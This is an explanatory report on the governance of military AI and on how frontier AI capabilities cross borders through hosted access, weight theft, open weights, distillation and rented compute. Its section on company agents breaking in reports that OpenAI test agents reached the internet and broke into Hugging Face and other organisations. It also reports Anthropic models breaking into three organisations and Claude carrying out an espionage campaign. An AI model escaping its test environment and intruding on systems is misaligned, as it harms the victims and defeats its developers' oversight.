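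Centralisation tends to slow negotiations. In 1947, 23 countries took about seven months to complete the first round of tariff cuts under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. The Uruguay Round, with 123 countries and a much longer agenda, lasted from 1986 to 1994. Large institutions can also be brittle, because their members find it very hard to adapt them to new circumstances. For example, the UN Security Council's permanent members still hold the veto they obtained in 1945.

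Cihon, Maas and Kemp had mixed views on forum shopping, in which states take an issue to whichever body is most likely to give them the result they want. In the 1980s the United States moved its campaign for stronger patent and copyright rules from the UN's intellectual property agency to the trade talks, where it could offer market access in return. Many poorer countries thought the move left them worse off. But Canada was also forum shopping when it took the landmine ban out of the deadlocked talks in Geneva.

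The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) proposed discussing military AI in the UN Disarmament Commission, an advisory body that works by consensus, which would give Russia a veto. In 2026 the United States opposed putting emerging technologies on the commission's agenda, and the commission could meet only informally, to discuss its own working methods. Russia continued to recommend the commission for these discussions, which Just Security called perhaps mischievous.

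Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that the design of a central body matters more than the principle of centralisation. They thought a well-designed body might help, but that a poorly designed one might be worse than fragmentation if states could not replace it. They expected fragmentation to last for now, and recommended watching whether the scattered bodies began to organise themselves.

### UNIDIR's ten steps

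Advocates of governance at several levels usually want global bodies to agree on principles, regional bodies to adapt them and build confidence between neighbours, and states to enforce them on their own forces. Persi Paoli and colleagues, at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), applied this division of work to military AI in a ten-step road map, with one global step, two regional steps and seven national ones.

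The global step is a UN process open to every state. States would begin with principles, borrowing language that governments have already accepted, such as that in UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. They would also agree on confidence-building measures, which are practical steps to lower the risk that states misread each other. For instance, governments might notify each other of certain exercises that use AI, or report accidents and near misses so others can learn from them.

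Regional organisations would set up their own working groups, write confidence-building measures suited to local conditions, and exchange lessons with other regions. Each government would then adopt a strategy, create boards to review risky projects, train its officers and revise its rules of engagement. It would also keep records of what its systems do, test them throughout their service life and control the quality of their data.

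A hypothetical case shows how the steps would work together. An army uses a surveillance drone whose software labels people as armed or unarmed. During an exercise near a border, the software mislabels a neighbouring country's patrol, and a soldier who trusts the label opens fire. Under the road map, the army would have tested the software beforehand, taught the soldier how often it fails, and told the neighbouring country about the exercise. Afterwards, officers would explain the mistake through a regional contact, technical experts would examine the drone's records, and the government would report the accident to the UN mechanism.

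This would be much better than silence. But the government would investigate itself, the neighbour would have no right to see the records, and nobody could penalise either for ignoring the procedure. "Enforcement" by states here means that each state disciplines its own army. Persi Paoli and colleagues do leave room for specialised forums to negotiate separate binding treaties on particular uses.

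They also put confidence-building at both the UN and the regional level, an approach with a precedent in cyber security. In 2013 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States, Russia and Ukraine, adopted measures such as naming official contacts for cyber incidents. UN members set up a worldwide directory of contacts in 2024. The earlier regional version gave diplomats something to copy. It did not stop Russian military hackers from cutting off electricity to parts of Ukraine in 2015, since official contacts are of little use when an attack is deliberate.

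### The summits on responsible military AI

The best test of the division of labour so far is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023. The organisers wanted to move the debate beyond autonomous weapons to uses such as intelligence and targeting, and to bring in companies and researchers. They invited every state except Russia, because it had invaded Ukraine. About 60 states endorsed the resulting "Call to Action", including the United States and China. A similar number endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, including the United States but not China.

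The United States also used the Hague summit to launch its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorsed the final version, published that November, made legally non-binding promises to review the legality of their military AI, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, test systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The February draft had called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but American officials dropped this from the final text. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but not China or Russia. Just Security reports that the Trump administration has since suspended work on it.

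Regional meetings informed the summits. In the first half of 2024 the organisers held five consultations, in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi, Santiago and online, and South Korea drew on them for the Seoul Blueprint. They held another five in 2025 to prepare for the third summit. Afina attended all five of the 2025 consultations for UNIDIR and summarises them in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*. Governments from Asia and the Pacific met in Seoul, those from Europe and North America in Geneva, those from West Asia and the Middle East in Islamabad, those from Africa in Nairobi, and those from Latin America and the Caribbean in New York.

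The regions agreed on more than one might expect. All of them wanted military AI to comply with international law and thought it was time to turn principles into working procedures. They had also become more convinced that companies should be part of the discussion, because engineers decide much of how a system behaves before any officer sees it. Participants worried about armed groups obtaining the technology, escalation between nuclear-armed states, and the combination of AI with cyber operations.

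Regions differed over what they needed the rules for. The Latin American and Caribbean meeting covered policing, border security and organised crime as well as war, because many of the region's governments expect to use the technology in those areas. According to TechCabal, an African technology publication, the great powers are concerned with fighting each other, while many African governments are concerned with insurgents, pirates and terrorists. A system trained for conventional war may work badly against people who wear no uniform and live among civilians, so a single testing standard might suit neither purpose. Regions also differed in expertise and equipment, and an army that cannot examine a supplier's software gains little from a principle that it should.

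After participants in the 2024 meetings recommended practical exercises, UNIDIR added one to each consultation in 2025. In these exercises, participants had to buy AI systems for a fictional crisis and deal with an incident. Governments also reported that they had written new defence strategies and improved their purchasing and legal reviews since 2024. However, the governments were describing their own progress, and two summit hosts, South Korea and Spain, paid for the study.

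### What happened at A Coruña

Spain postponed the third summit from September 2025 and held it in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries that attended endorsed its "Pathways to Action", and the United States and China both declined.

In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn attribute governments' reluctance to sign to politics rather than to the content of the summits' texts. They describe the commitments as typically common-sense ones, such as using AI in line with international humanitarian law, which already binds every state. But governments unsure where they stood with Washington did not want to sign principles that it might later oppose, and relations between the United States and Europe had become especially uncertain. Washington and Beijing had also sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul. The Dutch defence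 minister, Ruben Brekelmans, offered another explanation, a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear handicapping themselves against adversaries.

If governments were mainly waiting to see what Washington would do, support may recover when American policy settles, but if they feared falling behind, they will hesitate to accept stricter texts whoever is president. A third possibility is that some simply preferred another venue. Afina reports that many states would rather negotiate inside the UN than at the summits. Two months before A Coruña, 167 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI. That resolution only arranged a three-day meeting, so supporting it committed them to even less than endorsing the summit text, but the vote makes it unlikely that states had lost interest in the subject.

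Kenya has announced that it will host the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, the first in Africa. Horowitz and Kahn think middle powers should go ahead whether or not the great powers take part, and use the summits to train other countries' officials, as the suspended American declaration was meant to do. Most African armies will buy military AI systems from abroad, so learning how to test a product and question its seller could help them more than another statement of principles. But this training would not limit the armies that use military AI most.

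### The UN exchanges of 2026

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution asking the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI, and he published a report in June 2025. Another resolution in December 2025 arranged "informal exchanges" in Geneva. It was supported by 167 states and opposed by five, including the United States and Russia. The exchanges had a modest mandate. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, states were to share their views on the report and possible next steps, and officials would write a factual summary.

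Governments, researchers and companies met from 15 to 17 June 2026 to discuss military AI, but the United States stayed away. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the options ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Many participants thought faster decisions would leave commanders less time to notice errors, and some cited the American use of Maven in Iran. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. The participants could agree only that more talks would be useful.

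Just Security reports that most states wanted a permanent UN process and that many favoured a working group open to all members. Several thought it should concentrate on a few practical subjects, such as confidence-building. The General Assembly's disarmament committee, which could propose such a group, met in October, but the future of the Geneva weapons talks would not be settled until November. States therefore had to either risk setting up a rival to those talks or lose time waiting for them.

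The United States objects to the forum itself. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). In the disarmament committee's debate the following month, American diplomats said that the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence" in the military domain, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Kratsios had voiced a fear of a drift towards global governance at the Security Council, but that fear is hard to apply to the June exchanges, because a meeting that can produce only a factual summary is far from controlling anyone's army. A state that stays away also cannot help to draft whatever comes next.

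The United States has kept some ties to UN work on military AI. UNIDIR opened a research centre on AI, peace and security in June and announced a new forum within it in October. The centre has received money from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said the forum would bring together people from "every relevant sector" but was vague about what else it would do. That vagueness may make the forum more appealing to governments that otherwise agree on little.

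### Many forums or one blocked one

Critics of this arrangement say that when many bodies share a problem, none is responsible for it. In the hypothetical border shooting, the government could report to a UN mechanism, to its regional organisation, or privately to its neighbour. Officials in each place could reasonably assume that someone else was handling the case. Persi Paoli and colleagues themselves warn that specialised bodies that each examine a narrow use of AI may leave loopholes for malicious actors. Great powers can also choose the forum that suits them.

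| Forum | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summits | Endorsed the texts of 2023 and 2024, but not 2026 | Endorsed the 2023 text only | Not invited |
| US Political Declaration | Launched it, then suspended the work | Did not endorse it | Did not endorse it |
| UN exchanges, June 2026 | Stayed away | Supported a new UN process | Opposed binding measures |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Opposes treaty negotiations | Says it favours a treaty | Opposes treaty negotiations |

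Defenders of the arrangement reply that a single forum would probably have stalled. If states had put all their work on military AI into the Disarmament Commission, one American objection would have stopped it in 2026. The summits, by contrast, continued after losing American support. They had also helped to widen the UN's agenda, because the Netherlands and South Korea, which started REAIM, also sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions and brought the summits' broader subject into them. In May 2025, 96 states attended the Assembly's talks on autonomous weapons in New York, where they could discuss police use and sales to armed groups. The Geneva talks had largely left these subjects aside because they focused on the laws of war. Such links between forums are the kind of self-organisation that Cihon, Maas and Kemp recommended looking for.

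Extra forums help only if the same objection does not stop them all. Suppose objections block each forum in seven years out of ten. If three forums faced unrelated objections, all three would be blocked in the same year only about 34% of the time (0.7³). But if the same government objects in all three, and each needs its consent, all three are blocked 70% of the time. It therefore matters most that the forums make decisions differently. The Geneva weapons talks and the Disarmament Commission both need consensus, but the General Assembly can vote, and a summit can publish a text for whoever wants to sign it.

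This makes the decision-making rules of any new UN working group very important. A consensus rule would probably draw in the United States and Russia, as Just Security suggests it might, but the group would then add little to existing consensus forums. A group that votes could at least finish its principles and accident-reporting system, and leave both open for absent powers to join.

The objection about responsibility is hardest to answer for cyber operations. The June exchanges concentrated on targeting and military decisions, while a separate UN body, the Global Mechanism, deals with how states behave in computer networks. Criminal hacking falls under the UN cybercrime convention, which opened for signature in October 2025. The Global Mechanism also has a rival. PressAfrik reports that Russia proposed a resolution in October 2026 favouring a binding cyber treaty based on national sovereignty,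 and that Ukraine accused Russia of trying to control the Global Mechanism from outside because it could not do so from within. Russia called the criticism baseless.

Network defenders can work around much of this because engineers can apply a software patch without knowing which UN committee is in charge, but a government that wants to hold someone responsible for an attack by AI agents needs that information.

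## Whether a capability can be kept within borders

A regional ban on a weapon or a model achieves little if people inside the region can get the same thing from outside. The abilities of a frontier model can cross a border in five ways. A foreigner can use the model over a network, steal its weights, download weights the developer has published, train another model on its answers, or rent computers abroad to build a rival. Different people can stop each of these, and nobody can reverse the publication of weights.

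### Hosted models

Most users of a frontier model access it over the internet, from any country the provider serves, while the model runs in the provider's data centres. The provider keeps the weights, can monitor requests and can close an account at any time.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used its hosted model, Claude, in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations around the world. The group had obtained accounts even though Anthropic does not sell its models in China. Its targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and it broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few decision points, although some of the secrets Claude reported finding were invented or already public. The company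 noticed the activity in mid-September, spent ten days working out its extent, closed the accounts as it found them, and told the victims and the authorities. Booz Allen treats the campaign as the point at which AI moved from assisting hackers to carrying out attacks itself.

Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers did not keep the spies out, but the company could cut them off within days. A victim's government could not have done so unless it was the US government. However, a spy who loses one account can open another, or switch to an open-weight model running on hardware that no provider controls. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product, and it published few of the technical details outsiders would need to check who was behind the campaign.

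### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can use the newest model immediately, without an account. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) applied a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. No AI company then met the third level, which would probably be enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Keeping out a hostile state requires the fourth or fifth level.

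Companies have tightened their security since then. In May 2025 Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which helps because the files are so large. The published weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A thief could copy that much data in about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but would need more than four months at one megabit per second, which gives security staff time to notice.

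In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages on the company's AI chips and data-centre software for China's benefit. He had copied the files to a personal account over about a year. The stolen files did not include model weights, but successful thefts of weights may be missing from the public record because neither the thief nor the company has much reason to announce them.

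Only the developer can prevent such a theft, perhaps with help from its own government's security services. Export law adds little, because a thief would not apply for a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of advanced models, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule described in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

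### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so nobody needs to steal them. The developer can then no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore calls the risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. It also lists benefits for users, who can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a task and rely on nobody changing it.

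The Chinese company Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model released in February. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

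Researchers measure the lag as the time between an open model's release and that of the first hosted model that scored as well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December using an index of general ability. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a hosted model had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average general lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the newest figure for cyber abilities, based on Epoch's index of cyber tests.

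| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General | Average of the leaders since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (China) | Just under 7 months |
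| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |

The cyber figures suggest that open models are further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, though AISI regards the evidence on long attacks as weaker because it has fewer simulated networks to test on than short tasks. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by the summer of 2026. Hosted models have since made large advances, and AISI warns that its figures don't show whether open models will catch up as quickly this time. If the lag stayed at six or seven months, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, by about the middle of 2027.

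A lag of a few months matters when capabilities grow this fast. At the pace AISI estimated in February, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks roughly a third to a half as long as those the leading model can handle. But it can still do everything that alarmed governments half a year earlier.

The largest open models are also hard to run. A report by the software company Mozilla, summarised by Tom's Hardware, lists a set-up with at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, and the best open model that fits on a single server scores noticeably lower. A lone criminal therefore can't run the top models on a laptop, but anyone can rent the hardware or pay a company that already runs the model. The price of using a model is no great obstacle. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with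 GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable on that test.

Only the developer, or a government with authority over it, can prevent a model's release. China's government supports several of the companies that publish the best open models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), citing RedMonk, reports that Chinese models' share of company use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. Commercial pressure may do more than diplomacy to limit publication. Meta has moved from open to closed models, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest model, though a restrictive licence will not stop a criminal who already has the file.

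### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and uses the answers as training examples. The strong model's weights never leave the data centre, so securing them does not prevent distillation.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude against its terms of use. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These figures are Anthropic's own, and they measure how many answers the companies collected, not how much their models improved. All three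 companies employ capable researchers and might have closed much of the gap without Claude.

The White House stepped up its own accusations in late July, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. @IT reports that the administration hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Within days, 235 companies had signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models. The signatories included OpenAI and Google, whose own hosted models compete with open ones.

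The provider is best placed to stop distillation. It can look for accounts that ask suspiciously systematic questions, limit how much each customer may use, and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, but these measures also inconvenience honest customers. Lawsuits are a weaker tool. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, so providers instead allege breaches of their terms of service, which an American company would struggle to enforce against a Chinese one. Once an open-weight model is good enough to learn from, a developer can also distil it on its own computers, without a provider monitoring its use.

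### Renting computers abroad

The US government can require a licence to ship advanced chips to China. But a company can instead rent time on a chip in another country and send its data over the network. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast, that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of several cloud companies, including Oracle and Google. He added that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. Meta had roughly that much worldwide at the start of 2024.

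American officials first dealt with purchases. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, reminded suppliers that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for these chips wherever it operates. Quartz (2026) links the guidance to Chinese AI companies' operations in countries such as Malaysia. Renting remained largely separate. BIS had previously advised that a company selling computing power was not exporting anything, because it shipped no goods, software or technology to the customer, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

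BIS reversed that position in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main test. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company from a restricted country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The restricted countries are Macau and those under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

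Suppose the owner of a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, has 5,000 H100s and wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The chips left the United States lawfully years ago, but the owner must now get an American licence before starting the service. If the owner already provides the service, it has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers renting to an intermediary that trains models for the Chinese company. A data centre operator that will not answer questions about its customers may be unable to buy more chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises suppliers that BIS will then presume they know of a prohibited use.

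The limit restricts training much more than use. At 40% efficiency, a common assumption, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Keeping up with the frontier requires far more chips. The same 750 chips could run about eleven copies of Kimi K3 in Mozilla's 64-chip set-up, each serving many requests at once. A company that only wants to run attacks with an existing open model can therefore stay below the limit.

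The rule also has legal and political weaknesses. Before issuing it, BIS had supported a bill in Congress that would give it power over remote access, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new law. A data-centre company could cite that support when challenging the rule in court. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban. In January 2026 it had adopted the same approach to direct sales of some advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie, an international law firm. Washington was therefore making it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips in Malaysia in the same year that it made some chips easier to buy for use in China.

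Even so, the effect could be large. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Open-weight models would then probably lag further behind, since Moonshot makes the best one.

Enforcement depends partly on the countries where the data centres stand. BIS now requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, and it has threatened to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Four of the five countries belong to ASEAN, whose members could agree to make the same checks on customers,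 so that a developer turned away in Johor could not simply go to Indonesia. Regional rules could make a practical difference here, although the country that controls the chips would still have the most power.

### A flaw in shared software

Even perfect control over models and chips would leave all countries exposed to attacks on the software they share. An estimated 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after auditing the language with models from OpenAI and Google. Word of the flaws had leaked early. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget. Many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before sites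 could be repaired.

SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there was no news of mass exploitation at that point. The defenders had found the flaws first, using hosted models available to them as customers.

The flaw was equally dangerous to websites in Nairobi and Oslo, and the same patch fixed both. Governments had little part in writing the patch, but they can make organisations install it. The EU already requires operators of essential services, such as hospitals and electricity companies, to manage risks to their networks, and member states can fine those that do not. A regional rule like this reduces harm inside the region even if the attacker, the model and the flaw are all outside it.

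### When a company's own agents break in

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that autonomous agents had moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend and obtained some internal datasets and credentials. It did not know who was behind the attack, and it found no tampering with its public models and data. An AI system that sorts security alerts had flagged the attack. The company closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed the police. It then used AI to reconstruct the agents' actions in hours rather than the usual days.

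OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, describes the company's fuller account in August, which was less reassuring than the victim's. The agents had downloaded private source code and done much of the work within 13 hours. An unreleased model had played the largest part. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to see how far its models could go, because it expected them to stay in a closed test environment. One of its teams had noticed on 26 May that models were reaching the internet, and the company admitted that earlier signals could have led it to act sooner.

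It had missed other signs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Bielefeld, Germany, later found evidence that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. He thought catching this could have prevented the July break-in. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, and it passed his findings to Hugging Face.

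The same review found victims in several countries. The public learned of the Australian intrusion only about three months after it happened. By 25 September, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations, including governments and universities, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the total later passed 100 and that the company was searching about 50 petabytes of records for more. *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* cites OpenAI as saying that most of the activity reviewed by late September was routine, such as looking up public information. Other companies have had similar accidents. Anthropic said in July that its models had broken into three organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives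 EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

Stronger isolation of the test systems might have prevented these accidents, but only OpenAI or the US government could have required it. Other governments needed to know quickly, but OpenAI chose whom to notify and when, and it generally withholds the names of those affected. A duty to report such incidents to every affected country by a fixed deadline would have given Australia a right to the information but no control over OpenAI's research.

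### Drones, munitions and crews

Physical arms spread more slowly than software. Someone must build an armed drone, carry it across a border, store it, supply it with munitions and launch it within range of the target. Larger drones also need trained crews, control stations and workshops. Neighbours can watch ports and airfields, customs officers can open crates, and investigators can identify the maker from the wreckage.

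Under a convention in force since 2009, ECOWAS members may not import small arms or light weapons without an exemption, which the other members can oppose. They could extend this ban to armed drones, but it would not work for an open-weight model, because the model does not pass through a port and a ministry that already has a copy does not need to import one.

Containing hardware is still difficult. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases, some of them in Siberia, with 117 small drones smuggled into the country and hidden in trucks. In 2021 UN experts called the arms embargo on Libya "totally ineffective" because several governments were ignoring it. Weapon designs can also travel as files. Russia bought attack drones from Iran in 2022 and then set up a factory in Tatarstan to make its own. But each case left far more for outsiders to see than downloading a model does. Ukraine's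 operation took about 18 months to prepare, the experts in Libya could name ships and aircraft that had broken the embargo, and analysts followed the Russian factory's growth in satellite images.

Software weakens the advantage, because a manufacturer on another continent can send an update that makes an already inspected and approved drone autonomous. The region would still know how many drones its members had and roughly how far they could fly, but no longer what the drones would do without a pilot. It could still attach conditions to the hardware, such as requiring suppliers to declare updates or members to install them only after a new inspection.

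### How far concentration helps

Belfield argued in 2024 that frontier AI might be easier to control than nuclear material. Training the newest models takes huge and expensive data centres, so regulators can concentrate on the world's 5 to 10 largest developers. At many steps in the AI supply chain, only one to three companies can do the work, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that export nuclear technology.

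The provider of a hosted model can end a customer's access within hours, leaving the customer with only the answers it already has. Arms exporters have never had this kind of control. The United States stopped supplying Iran with weapons in 1979, yet Iran was still flying its American F-14 fighters more than 40 years later. A government can cut off every foreign user of a hosted model at once, as the United States did with two American models in June 2026. The best cyber capability is easier to withdraw than physical weapons for as long as it exists only in hosted form.

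That period has recently lasted between four and seven months. Concentration determines who reaches a capability first, but others can still reach it later with fewer chips, better methods or a rival model's answers. Belfield wrote that his proposals would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending on ever more computing power. Cutting off a hosted model also takes it away from defenders, who may then have to rely on an open-weight one, as Hugging Face did in July.

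Publishing weights remains the most open pathway, since American and Chinese companies both publish capable models and neither government forbids it. Providers can reduce distillation but not fully prevent it, because they cannot reliably tell a rival from a busy customer. Small rentals of computing power are deliberately left unrestricted, and nobody outside the AI companies can judge how well they guard their weights. Large rentals and hosted models are the easiest to block, and it is mostly the United States and its companies that can do so. The EU could ban the sale of an open-weight model in Europe, but it could not remove the copy on an attacker's server. It could use the months before such a model appears to get known flaws repaired. The autumn's attackers mostly exploited known weaknesses, so at present many system owners are not using that time.

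## Who controls access when a model is built in one country

The company that runs a hosted model can choose its customers, but its home government can overrule the choice. In 2026 Anthropic chose who could use Claude Mythos, a family of models unusually good at finding software flaws, and the US government overruled its choice. Foreign governments that wanted the models for defence had to persuade Anthropic and, from June, the US government too.

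### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not release it to the public. According to The Indian Express, the company said the model had found severe vulnerabilities, including one that had gone unnoticed for nearly three decades, in "every major operating system and web browser". A public release would have given attackers the same ability before anyone had repaired the flaws. Anthropic therefore gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses first.

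The first group consisted of 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and another 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. This made sense because a fix by Apple or Microsoft reaches users in every country. But hospitals and electricity companies also run older or locally written software that no American supplier will check. To find out how exposed they are, a national agency needs to use the model or at least see someone else's results.

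Few European agencies could do either. Of eight national cybersecurity agencies that Politico asked, only Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked from those talks but had not been able to test it. Yoshua Bengio told Politico that he found it deeply concerning that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks.

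The EU's AI Act gave regulators little help. Laura Caroli, who worked on drafting it, thought the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. The Commission still had some basis for claiming that the Act applied, because EU guidelines also cover a company's internal use of a model if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there. It said it was examining the question. Even so, a developer may, perversely, have fewer obligations to European regulators for a model it considers too dangerous to sell than for a safer one that it sells.

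### What British expertise bought

Britain had no comparable law, but AISI tested Mythos Preview and published an assessment within about a week of the announcement. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute had already acted on its findings.

The Decoder attributes this access mainly to the institute's staff. The British government founded the institute in 2023, gave it £100 million, and hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By April 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. The EU's AI Office employed more than 125 people but had struggled to recruit specialists, because its pay scales were rigid and its hiring was so slow that candidates took other jobs. The British institute could pay above standard rates.

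This explanation is plausible because AISI gives developers free expert testing, whereas a regulator mostly brings questions and possible fines. But Britain is also one of America's closest intelligence partners, and it is unclear from the April episode alone how much that mattered. France and Spain have set up their own AI institutes. These may help their governments, but they also compete with the EU's office for a small number of specialists.

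### The order of 12 June

By June Anthropic had extended the preview to more countries and to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government. That figure comes from *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had discussed access with a handful of Indian organisations but had not yet provided it.

On 9 June Anthropic released two new versions that shared one underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, passed risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and the company offered it only to a small group of security experts and infrastructure providers.

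Three days later the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The government was concerned that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026) describes the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

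Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans. It said this was the only way to ensure compliance, presumably because it could not sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality overnight. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need nationality checks.

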